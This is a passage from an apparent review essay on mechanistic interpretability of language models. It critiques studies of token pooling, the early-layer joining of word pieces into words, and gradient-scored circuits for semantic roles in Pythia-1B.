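| Gemma-2B | Synonym | 99.80 | 97.46 | 60.66 | 8.69 |
| Gemma-2B | Hypernym | 98.97 | 90.58 | 80.06 | 10.99 |

These prompts contain only one informative word, so the context can't compensate for damage to that word. The table appears to strongly support late composition, since Llama3-8B still loses more than three quarters of its answers at 25% depth.

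But the paper's examples make it unclear what the method merged. In one, word-level pooling changes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B's hypernym for "hotel" from "building" to "room". "Hotel", "is", "a", "type" and "of" are all common words that the tokeniser almost certainly keeps whole, so there should have been nothing to merge. The "voice" example has the same problem. The paper prints these words in quotation marks, and if the marks were part of the prompt, the merged groups may have included them. In models that use a start token, the groups may have included that token instead. In either case, some of the damage on these tasks would not come from joining word pieces.

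The choice of pooling function also matters more than the paper's conclusions suggest. At 75% depth on the hypernym task, GPT-2 small lost 91.16 points with mean pooling and 1.87 with last-token pooling. Qwen2.5-3B lost 71.45 and 9.43 points respectively, and GPT-2 large, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B show the same pattern. In these five models, the last token of the group evidently held nearly everything the later layers still needed, and averaging caused the damage. A large drop under mean pooling therefore does not show that a model has yet to combine the tokens into a word.

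### Phrase-level results

For phrases, the groups come from a parser called Benepar. Aljaafari and colleagues checked it against human-annotated trees for 1,000 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They measured 95.6% accuracy, but only for the top level of the tree, which contains the largest phrases in each sentence. The test items are WordNet definitions, which have no annotated trees, so the parser's accuracy on them is unknown.

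The damage was much greater than for words. On the definition task, two of the models lost the following numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Pooling | 1% | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Mean | 89.91 | 78.18 | 42.06 | 24.22 |
| GPT-2 large | Last token | 91.08 | 86.27 | 32.81 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean | 94.37 | 89.89 | 74.71 | 62.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Last token | 89.20 | 88.15 | 39.90 | 2.38 |

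The paper leaves out the phrase-level figures for Gemma-2B and the Llama models because their outputs had become unusable.

Aljaafari and colleagues argue that a mismatch between the parser's phrases and the model's own grouping would be a finding. They reason that if models had a human-like syntax localised at some layer, grouping tokens by that syntax should do little harm. I think this inference is too strong, because a transformer could compose a phrase correctly and still keep useful information at several of the phrase's token positions.

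The size of the merged phrases also matters, but the paper reports how much pooling shortened the prompts only for words, not for phrases. If the method merged phrases at the top level, where the parser was checked, a whole 20-word definition could have become one vector.

The results at 100% depth suggest a further problem with mean pooling. A model predicts its answer from the vector at the prompt's final position, and by the last layer other positions can barely affect that vector. Yet mean pooling at that depth lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 62.21 points, compared with 2.38 for last-token pooling. The most likely reason is that the prompt's final "a" belongs to a phrase such as "is called a", so mean pooling blends the vector that holds the answer with its neighbours, while last-token pooling leaves it intact. This damage is unrelated to how the model composes the definition, and it probably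 affects the mean-pooling figures at other depths too.

### The control conditions

As with ablation, merging might do damage only because it gives the model unfamiliar input. Aljaafari and colleagues tested this with three variants of word-level pooling on the definition task. The first rescales each merged vector to the original norm. The second repeats the merged vector at every position of the word, so the sequence keeps its full length. The third merges random groups of tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remained in fine-tuned models, averaged over the four pooling functions.

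| Condition | Gemma-2B, 25% | Gemma-2B, 75% | Llama3-3B, 25% | Llama3-3B, 75% | GPT-2 large, 25% | GPT-2 large, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word groups | 67.4 | 80.5 | 68.9 | 85.1 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| Rescaled | 58.5 | 80.0 | 67.1 | 82.9 | 95.0 | 96.6 |
| Broadcast | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 6.2 |
| Random groups | 23.8 | 48.0 | 39.0 | 77.1 | 37.0 | 77.9 |

Results vary widely around the averages. At 25% depth, for example, the fine-tuned Llama3-3B kept about 94% of its answers under mean pooling but 10% under last-token pooling.

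Rescaling the merged vectors made little difference except in Gemma-2B at 25% depth, so their norm is not the main cause of the damage. Broadcasting caused severe damage. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude from this that shortening the sequence isn't the main cause either, and that models rely on fine-grained features at separate token positions.

The broadcast figures seem inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Broadcasting a single-token word changes nothing, because it puts the same vector back in the same place. Roughly half of GPT-2's prompts had no split words, so its accuracy should have stayed near 50% or higher even if it failed on every prompt that had them, but it fell below 10%. The broadcast condition must have altered far more than the split words, and the paper does not explain how.

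Random grouping did worse than word grouping in every model and at both depths. Aljaafari and colleagues take this to confirm that the damage reflects linguistic structure and not unfamiliar input. But they do not state whether the random groups matched the word groups in number and size, or whether the tokens in each group were adjacent. GPT-2 large's score of 37.0% suggests that the random groups merged more tokens, because matched groups would also have left many prompts unchanged. A fairer control would merge the same number of adjacent tokens across word boundaries, such as the end of one word with the start of the next.

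### Distributed composition or early joining

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude from these results that composition is spread across the network's layers. An earlier version of the study, *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2024), made the stronger claim that no specific layer integrates tokens into unified representations.

The same data allow a different reading, at least for words. If random grouping really does more harm than word grouping, then words are already partly stable units inside the model. The timing also fits. Of the damage that mean pooling does to Llama3-8B on definitions at 1% depth, beyond what remains at 100%, about 82% has gone by 25% depth:

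(24.99 − 5.87) / (24.99 − 1.77) = 19.12 / 23.22 ≈ 0.82

The figure for Llama3-3B is 75%. A model that joins word pieces in its first layers would produce this kind of curve. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues hypothesise in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that early layers map token sequences to word-like representations.

Other models fit this reading less well. By 25% depth, the corresponding damage has fallen by 47% in GPT-2 large and by only 31% in Qwen2.5-3B. The large drops on synonyms and hypernyms are also evidence against this reading, unless they come from quotation marks or the start token. If Llama's start token was merged with the first word, part of the early fall in Llama may be unrelated to words. Early joining is plausible on this evidence, but it needs support from experiments that intervene on word pieces more precisely.

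The two readings are compatible, since a model could join word pieces early and compose phrases over many later layers. The phrase-level results would help test this, but merging the final position makes them unreliable.

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Merging can also do less damage at later layers because those layers no longer attend to the definition. Once attention heads have copied the relevant information to the final position, merging the earlier tokens has little effect, whether or not the model ever composed them into words and phrases.

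An earlier study by the same researchers gives some idea of when this happens. In *The Mechanics of Conceptual Interpretation in GPT Models*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2024) applied causal tracing to the definition task in GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. They added random noise to the definition's token vectors at the input, which spoiled the answer, then restored clean values at one token position at a time and measured how far the correct answer recovered. For MLPs and attention, they restored a window of ten layers at once.

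Among the ten states with the largest effects for each of 818 definitions, the MLP states formed two clusters, one in early layers such as 0, 3 and 4, and the other around layers 17 to 19. The early ones were often at words closely related to the answer, such as "boundary" in the definition of "edge". The attention states clustered around layers 16 to 18, and about 99% of them were at the last token of the prompt. A fine-tuned Spanish version of the model showed broadly similar patterns.

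This suggests that much of the transfer to the final position happens at around 60% of GPT-J's depth. If the newer models behave similarly, the small drops from word-level pooling at 75% and 100% depth are only weak evidence about composition. The 60% figure is rough, though, because a window of ten layers covers more than a third of the network.

The study also reports that the most important residual-stream states are in the top layers at the last token. The design almost guarantees this result, because restoring the final vector restores the answer regardless of how the model arrived at it.

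### Model size and training

Aljaafari and colleagues report that larger models are more fragile under pooling, but comparisons within each model family are mixed. The table shows the drops under mean pooling, with sizes in ascending order. It uses 75% depth for synonyms and hypernyms because most models fail almost completely at 25%.

| Family | Definitions, 25% | Synonyms, 75% | Hypernyms, 75% |
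|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, large | 2.74, 4.94 | 94.23, 27.59 | 91.16, 29.85 |
| Llama3-3B, 8B | 8.08, 5.87 | 39.30, 50.55 | 24.47, 24.39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 4.21, 4.45, 8.59 | 66.32, 22.21, 69.60 | 77.96, 18.72, 71.45 |

On definitions, the claim holds for GPT-2 and Qwen but not for Llama. The paper itself describes Llama3-3B as more vulnerable than Llama3-8B. On synonyms and hypernyms, GPT-2 small is far more fragile than GPT-2 large, and the middle-sized model is the most robust of the three Qwen models.

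Item selection complicates even the comparisons that support the claim. Larger models answer more questions correctly, so their test sets probably include harder items, where the right answer scored only slightly higher than the alternatives and a small disturbance would more easily change the result. Testing every model in a family on only the items they all get right would remove this problem.

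Fine-tuning on the tasks often made the drops in performance smaller. Gemma-2B's drop under maximum pooling at 1% depth fell from 97.91 to 57.58 points, but Llama3-8B's drop under mean pooling barely changed, from 24.99 to 23.42. Aljaafari and colleagues take the remaining drops as a sign that the limitation is in the architecture, not the training. Three passes of ordinary fine-tuning can't establish that, because the objective doesn't reward a model for tolerating merged tokens.

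*CARMA* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) adds two terms to the fine-tuning objective. One strengthens the statistical dependence between related tokens, and the other discourages abrupt changes from layer to layer. With pooling at 1% depth on the definition task, the paper reports a gain of 16.89% for Gemma-2B but only about 1% for Llama-3B and Qwen-3B. Training can therefore change how a model responds to pooling, but these two terms do not do so reliably.

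### The information-theoretic explanation

To explain why composition would be spread out, Aljaafari and colleagues turn to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. Training optimises a model's final layer to be informative about the next token and does not directly constrain earlier layers. Tokenisers remove much of the redundancy between neighbouring tokens, and merging two tokens that share little information loses a lot. Training therefore favours keeping tokens separate and integrating them late. Early pooling does the most harm because it forces this integration too soon.

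The difficulty is that later layers cannot gain information about the input. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer before, and the data processing inequality, which the paper itself cites, implies that such a step can only preserve or lose information. If X is the input and R₅ and R₁₀ are the vectors after layers 5 and 10, then:

I(X; R₁₀) ≤ I(X; R₅)

The same holds for information about the next token, Y. Suppose four prompts are equally likely, and two continue with "dog" and two with "cat". If a layer gives all four prompts different vectors, those vectors carry 2 bits of information about the prompt and 1 bit about the next token. No later layer can raise either number. But training can change the form of the information so that the model's final step can turn it into a prediction.

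In practice, models don't seem to lose any information about the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard left-to-right transformer almost surely gives different prompts different last-token vectors. The only exceptions are sets of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of producing and that ordinary training does not lead into. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not cover deliberate rounding of the numbers. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons across six language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof.

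Last-token pooling at 25% depth keeps the vector at the final position of the prompt, which in principle identifies every token before it. The pooling therefore removes no information about the input, yet it lowers Llama3-8B's performance on the definition task by 94.57 points. Mutual information in the ordinary sense cannot explain this drop.

The explanation can still hold if it is about information the remaining layers can use. Suppose one number encodes "m" as 0.1 and another encodes "al" as 0.02. Their sum, 0.12, still determines both pieces if no other pair has the same sum, but a component that learned to read the two numbers separately will misread it. In this version of the explanation, models delay integration because their later layers work best with separate token vectors, and pooling hurts because it puts the information in the wrong form for those layers.

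Aljaafari and colleagues do not measure either kind of information, and their account is not the only one that could explain why early pooling does more harm. If a model simply joins word pieces in its first few layers, pooling before it has done so would also do the most harm. But if, as they propose, low redundancy between tokens delays integration, a model trained on smaller, more redundant pieces, such as single characters, should tolerate merging at an earlier layer than an otherwise identical model trained on ordinary tokens.

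## Joining word pieces into words in the first layers

A tokeniser has a limited vocabulary, so it keeps frequent words whole and cuts rarer ones into pieces. For example, Feucht and colleagues note that Llama 2's tokeniser cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It also cuts "Hawaii" into two pieces but "hawaii" into four. Many other languages need more tokens than English. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that Qwen3's tokeniser uses over four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English, and about ten times as many for Odia.

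To use what it has learned about patrolling, a model that receives the word as "pat" and "rolling" needs a vector for the whole word, because the meaning cannot be derived from the pieces. The last piece is the first position where the model can combine information from all of them. Researchers call forming this vector detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who found neurons that responded to "Libertarian" although their model received it in two pieces.

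### The inner lexicon

The first detailed account came from Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 English words of two to four pieces and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords by Llama2-7B's vector at the last piece. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose quickly between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61% with the vector at the second-to-last piece, so the distinction depends on the word being complete.

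To find out whether the vector also identifies the word, they split single-token words artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". In more than 80% of cases, the layer 15 vector at the last piece was closer to the original word's input vector than to that of any other vocabulary entry. Words that the tokeniser itself splits have no vocabulary entry, so the researchers instead inserted their last-piece vectors into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed whichever layer the vector came from.

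Kaplan and colleagues call the words that a model can rebuild in this way its inner lexicon. Several vectors may contribute to a word, and more than one layer may store it, so the term does not mean a list with one entry per word.

They argue that the MLPs supply these entries. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers, the share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. This test is partly circular, since they chose the outputs for their resemblance to the word and then measured that same resemblance. In a more convincing test, they split the names of countries and had the model complete sentences about their capitals. Accuracy was 88% with the MLPs intact, 74% after removing random MLP outputs, and 41% after removing the ones that resembled the country's name.

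The readout method that requires a word's vector to resemble a vocabulary entry finds the word around layer 15, while the method that only requires the model to be able to use the vector finds it at layers 5 to 7. Neither method shows which components built the vector.

### Paired splits

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to find those components. They count layers from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the second of Llama2-7B's 32 layers.

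They too split single-token words artificially, so that they can compare the result with the unsplit word. They measure success by canonicity, the cosine similarity at Layer 30 between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the unsplit word. Some splits work much better than others. The model predicts nearly the same continuations after "ad" + "vanced" as after "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token matched the unsplit word's 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

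The researchers then paired a successful split with a failed one in two ways:

- **Same last piece.** "Po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48. The last position starts with the same vector in both, so any later difference there must have come from the first piece through attention.
- **Same first piece.** "Fo" + "lder" scores 0.94 and "fo" + "od" 0.51. Attention has almost the same information to carry in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

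They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. In each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run and measured how far the final vector moved towards the successful word.

### Attention and the MLP at Layer 1

For pairs with the same last piece, patching the attention output at layer 1 was most effective. It raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap to the successful split's own score of 0.91. Patching anything in layer 0 had no effect. Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 accounted for most of this effect, together closing 39% of the gap. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' observation that the last piece of a word attends unusually strongly to the piece before it in layers 1 and 2, but not in layer 0.

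With the patch, the model's top prediction also matched the one for the successful word in 27.6% of failed splits, up from 3.5%. The share was 60.4% for the successful splits, and only 3.9% for failed splits patched with the attention output from an unrelated word.

For pairs with the same first piece, patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but patching the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention first brings a signal from the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP then combines it with the embedding of the last piece.

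The second result doesn't by itself show that the MLPs combine the pieces. An MLP that used no information about "fo" would still produce different outputs for "lder" and "od", and patching would transfer that difference. Pairs with the same last piece avoid this problem, because their MLP inputs at that position differ only in what attention has brought in. In these pairs, patching a single MLP closed at most 28% of the gap, at Layer 2, and the effect declined gradually in later layers. So the MLP outputs depend on both pieces, but the combining seems less concentrated in any one layer than the transfer.

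Ablation also suggests that word pieces are joined in a narrow band of layers. Switching off the Layer 1 MLP at the last piece lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and switching off the Layer 0 MLP had a similar effect. Beyond Layer 3, switching off any one MLP left canonicity above 0.93.

It is less clear whether the MLP looks words up or computes them. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4 and found that canonicity changed smoothly, with no threshold. They think this rules out retrieval of discrete entries, which is how Kaplan and colleagues describe the process. I don't think it does, because adding a growing multiple of a fixed vector can change the result smoothly even if the vector came from a lookup. Varying the strength of the attention signal entering the MLP would be a better test.

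### A word in three pieces

In longer words, the pieces between the first and the last can pass on the first piece's signal. Busigin and Pinter tested this by replacing the vector at a middle piece in a successful run with the one from the failed run. The middle piece was the same in both runs, so any harm at the last position had to come from information that the middle position had gathered from elsewhere in the word.

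The name "Layla", which Mehta and colleagues report as the pieces "L", "ay" and "la", can illustrate the steps. The timings below are for three-piece words in Llama2-7B.

1. In Layer 0, the MLP processes each piece separately.
2. In Layers 1 and 2, attention brings information about "L" to "ay" and about "ay" to "la". At each position, the MLPs begin to combine it with the local piece.
3. The vector at "ay" now contains information about "L" as well. Replacing this vector does the most harm just after Layer 2, which suggests that "la" picks up much of the relayed signal in Layer 3.
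4. By Layer 3, the vector at "la" carries enough information about the middle piece to close 80% of the gap between pairs that differ only there. For the first piece, this takes until Layer 5.

Mehta and colleagues observed a similar sequence by decoding the vectors for the actual word. They could read "Lay" at the word piece "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" at "la" in the fifth. They found this step-by-step merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

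Replacing the middle vector in a three-piece word lowered canonicity by at most 9%, so the last position probably gets information directly from the first piece as well as through the relay. In five-piece words, replacing all three middle vectors lowered canonicity by 21%. Each relay partly compensates for damage to the others. Longer words need only a few more layers, with two-piece words reaching the 80% mark by Layer 2 and six-piece words by Layer 6.

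### Position encoding and depth

Busigin and Pinter found both stages in all twelve models they tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers involved depended on how the model represents token positions. Rotary encoding uses a position-dependent angle to rotate the vectors that an attention head compares, so the comparison directly reflects the distance between two tokens. With learned absolute positions, the model adds a learned vector for each position at the input, and heads must compute distances from these vectors. A third method, ALiBi, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

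For pairs that differ in the first piece, the table shows the first layer at which patching the whole vector at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Total layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
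| Pythia-1B | Rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the range as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position embeddings and 5 to 10 layers for models with learned position embeddings. For words split into two pieces, the rotary models all fall between 1 and 3 layers.

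The split holds for the number of layers but not for relative depth. Pythia-1B, which uses rotary positions, reaches the 80% mark after 4 of its 16 layers, or 25% of its depth, while GPT-2 XL, which uses learned positions, takes 8 of 48, or 17%.

The table also shows when the information has arrived. The word vector may not be complete by then, because all the later layers still run after the patch. To find out when the model combines the word pieces, the researchers put MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones. The damage peaked in Layers 1 to 4 in models with rotary position embeddings and later in models with learned position embeddings, whose two stages together span roughly Layers 5 to 12.

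They suggest, but have not tested, that a rotary head can pick out the previous token precisely and fetch its information in one step, while a model with learned positions first needs several layers to recover distances. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 complicates this explanation somewhat. They showed from the weights alone that the first attention layer already favours nearby tokens, and that some heads favour tokens that belong together, such as "Liber" for "tarian". Yet in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the whole vector after Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. A general preference for nearby tokens may be too imprecise to move the information in one step.

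The comparison between GPT-J and GPT-Neo supports a role for position encoding, since both use GPT-2's tokeniser and were trained on the same dataset, the Pile. But GPT-J is also more than four times as large, so size could also explain the difference. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would show whether it has an effect.

### Detecting failed words early

If the early layers determine whether a word forms, the outcome should be detectable in their vectors. Busigin and Pinter averaged the Layer 2 vectors of successful and failed splits in Llama2-7B and used the difference between the averages as a probe direction. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a random successful split scores higher than a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The probe reached 0.94 on isolated words and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences. A probe fitted to isolated words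 still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences.

The researchers made the task easier by keeping only the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, which left out the uncertain middle. The probe may also have learned which last pieces tend to fail, since several of the worst splits end in a single letter, such as "show" + "n" and "media" + "n". Splits of the same word never appeared in both the training and test data, but words with the same last piece could. Testing the probe on last pieces absent from the training data would show how much of its score comes from the joining itself.

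### Whether one vector can replace the pieces

Later layers can still attend to the earlier pieces, but Feucht and colleagues found some evidence that the last piece takes on a new function. They trained linear probes on two Llama models to recover nearby tokens from each vector. At the last piece of a word or name, the probes' accuracy fell quickly in the early layers, both for the preceding pieces and for the last piece itself. It did not fall this way at other tokens. The information may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

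Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to regenerate whole names from the vector at their last token. With Phi-2, they recovered the exact name in about 64% of cases from that vector alone, and in 93% when the model was also given the original text. They conclude that the last token does not generally store the entire name. Exact spelling is a strict criterion, though, and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning.

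A more practical test is to remove the pieces and see whether the model still works. Kaplan and colleagues converted last-piece vectors into new vocabulary entries for Llama2-7B, refined them with a short training run, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the original model. For words in the inner lexicon, one vector can therefore replace several with little loss of accuracy, at least after some adjustment. Last-token pooling may have done more damage because it merges vectors without any adjustment, and it may also have deleted the start token.

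Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models*, trained a small separate module to replace frequent spans of two to four tokens with single input vectors. This shortened Wikipedia text by 36% and raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only from 13.4 to 13.8. The module learned to produce vectors that suit the model, so the result doesn't show that the model builds such vectors itself.

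### From words to phrases

Busigin and Pinter's causal evidence covers only English words that also exist as single tokens. These words appeared whole in the training data, and the model already has a vector for each. Rare names and technical terms may form differently. Kaplan and colleagues could never decode some words, which suggests that some do not form a single vector.

Their only evidence on phrases comes from a control experiment. They paired two-word sequences that share a second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and patched the Layer 1 attention output at that word. This closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The mechanism that joins word pieces therefore seems to do little for ordinary neighbouring words. But the researchers did not choose the sequences to test phrase meaning, and the experiment can't show where a model combines "red"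 with "car".

Familiar multi-word names may be closer to split words than to phrases of that kind. Feucht and colleagues found the same loss of token information in names such as "Star Wars". Morand and colleagues could recover only 9% of random three-token sequences from the last vector, a far lower share than for names. The relevant distinction may be between expressions that a model has learned as units, including some phrases, and new combinations.

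The causal evidence thus supports early joining of pieces into words, but Aljaafari and colleagues' finding that composition is spread across layers may still hold for phrases and sentences. Joining pieces is also a different kind of task from joining words. "Ort" and "astern" contribute no meanings to "northeastern", so joining them is closer to recognising a word than to semantic composition, whereas "red car" requires the model to combine two meanings it already has.

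## Circuits for semantic roles such as instrument and location

A model that has a vector for each word in a sentence still has to work out who did what to whom. In a July 2026 paper, Aljaafari and colleagues looked for the components that handle eight semantic roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, topic, location and time. They call their method COMPASS, for Compositional Predicate–Argument Semantic Structure. The predicate is usually the verb, and its arguments are the participants in the event. Assigning each participant its role is called binding.

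Most of the results come from Pythia-1B, whose developers released copies of the model from many points in its training. The researchers also tested Pythia-14M, Pythia-410M and LLaMA-1B.

### Prompts that differ only in the preposition

COMPASS uses pairs like the two courier prompts, where "to the" calls for a goal ("office") and "with the" for an instrument ("truck"). Both prompts have the same agent, verb and theme.

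The researchers generated the prompts from templates and took the target words from lists of nouns typical of one role, such as "hammer" for instruments and "plan" for topics. Some of the sentences are strange. In one pair, "The driver sent the wall to the" has the target "office", and "The driver sent the wall about the" has the target "plan".

They kept a pair only if the model's most likely next word was the target in both prompts. For Pythia-1B this left about 6,300 pairs, ranging from 491 for topic to 1,212 for instrument. The filter is reasonable because a circuit is hard to interpret if the model fails the task. But each prompt has only one most likely next word, so the remaining pairs may contain few different answers. If "office" is the answer to most of the goal prompts, a component that simply makes "office" likely after "to the" would look like part of a goal circuit.

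### Scoring the connections between components

Ordinary activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. COMPASS scores the connections between components, called edges, which far outnumber the components themselves. A component's output stays in the residual stream, so every component in a later layer can take it as input. Pythia-1B has 120 pairs of layers, each with 81 pairs of components, which makes 9,720 edges. The true number is higher because an attention head has several separate inputs.

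COMPASS therefore estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to find neurons whose activity both differs between two prompts and affects the output. It scores each neuron by multiplying the difference by the effect, so a neuron scores close to zero if either is close to zero.

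For an edge from component u to component v, the score is:

score(u → v) = Δu · ḡv

Δu is u's output on the clean prompt minus its output on the corrupted one. ḡv is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, where the loss is the negative log probability of the right word. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes plain edge attribution patching as scalable but imperfect. One of its problems is saturation. When a model already assigns "office" a probability close to 1, small changes barely affect the loss, so the gradient is close to zero even for a component that helped to produce that probability.

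Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. COMPASS uses five inputs. Only the preposition differs in the courier pair, so the first input has a vector one fifth of the way from "with" to "to", the second has a vector two fifths of the way, and the last is the clean prompt.

Here is an invented example with two-entry vectors. Suppose u's output is (0.8, 0.1) on the clean prompt and (0.2, 0.5) on the corrupted one, so Δu = (0.6, −0.4). The gradients at v are:

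| Distance from corrupted to clean prompt | Gradient at v |
|---|---|
| 20% | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| 40% | (−1.2, 0.4) |
| 60% | (−0.7, 0.3) |
| 80% | (−0.4, 0.2) |
| 100% | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| Average | (−0.8, 0.3) |

The edge score is then:

0.6 × (−0.8) + (−0.4) × 0.3 = −0.48 − 0.12 = −0.60

By this estimate, replacing what v receives from u with its clean value would lower the loss by 0.60, making "office" about 1.8 times as likely. The gradient at the clean prompt alone would have given a score of only −0.16.

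For each role, Aljaafari and colleagues kept the 200 edges with the largest absolute scores, at most about 2% of all edges. These edges and the nodes they connect (heads and MLPs) make up the role's circuit.

### How much of the task the circuit preserves

The researchers then measured each circuit's faithfulness. In symbols, the formula is:

faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(E) − M(∅))

M is the share of prompts for which the model's top prediction is the target word. M(C) is its value with only the circuit's edges active, M(E) with all edges active, and M(∅) with none.

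For the fully trained Pythia-1B, figures from one of the control experiments imply a faithfulness of 0.636 for instrument and 0.784 for location. The filter should make M(E) equal 1, so if M(∅) is close to 0, the circuits alone produce the right word for roughly 64% and 78% of the prompts, which is a lot for 200 edges. Over a third of the performance on instruments, and about a fifth on locations, still depends on edges outside the circuit.

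The paper describes faithfulness as a measure of how indispensable a circuit is, but the formula measures whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether the circuit is necessary, a researcher has to switch it off and leave everything else on. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if other components can do the same job.

### How concentrated the circuits are

According to the published abstract, 89–92% of attribution lies within 28 nodes. In Pythia-1B, the top 20 nodes reach that share for the four roles in the main analysis (the first four in the table). A node's share is the combined strength of its incoming edges.

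| Role | Share of top 5 nodes | Share of top 20 nodes | Nodes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | 39.5% | 90.6% | 25 |
| Instrument | 49.2% | 91.7% | 23 |
| Location | 48.3% | 89.7% | 25 |
| Time | 46.6% | 91.0% | 24 |
| Goal | 50.7% | 93.1% | 22 |
| Path | 34.8% | 88.9% | 25 |
| Source | 42.1% | 91.7% | 23 |
| Topic | 44.4% | 90.8% | 25 |

These percentages are less striking than they look because they cover only attribution within a circuit that the researchers had already cut to 200 edges. The final circuits have 31 to 36 nodes. If every node had an equal share, the top 20 would hold 56% to 65% of the total. The top five would hold 14% to 16%, so a few nodes do stand out. But each circuit contains roughly a quarter of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, and the percentages leave out any attribution on the thousands of edges that were removed.

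The concentration also appears suspiciously early in training. According to an earlier version of the preprint, the top 20 nodes held about 90% of attribution by step 1,000 of 143,000. With less than 1% of training complete, the model probably represents semantic roles only crudely, so the method itself may produce much of the concentration. Applying COMPASS to prompt pairs that differ in something other than a role would show how much of it comes from the method.

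### The depth of the circuits

The circuits are distributed across most of the network's depth. For each role, the researchers drew a diagram of the strongest connections, with 18 to 22 nodes. A few of these nodes are attention heads, and the other 14 to 16 are MLPs, except for up to two that could be the model's input and output. Pythia-1B has one MLP in each of its 16 layers, so every diagram must include MLPs from at least 12 layers.

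These circuits are much more localised in the attention heads than in the MLPs. The path circuit includes 2 of the model's 128 heads and the time circuit includes 7, but both include nearly all the MLPs. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which divides a layer's attention output among eight heads but treats its MLP as one component.

The scoring also favours later layers. A component in the last layer can receive edges from 135 components in earlier layers, while one in the second layer can receive them from only nine. A component that sends important information to many others but receives little gets a low score.

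A role circuit can leave out most of the model's heads and still run from the first layers to the last, which is consistent with the pooling study's conclusion that composition is distributed across layers.

### The recurring heads and their proposed functions

Three heads appear in most of the circuits. The counts below come from the paper's list of heads for each role. Its main text gives slightly lower counts for two of the three heads.

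| Head | Circuits that include it | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 0 | 6 of 8 | Extracting features in the middle layers |
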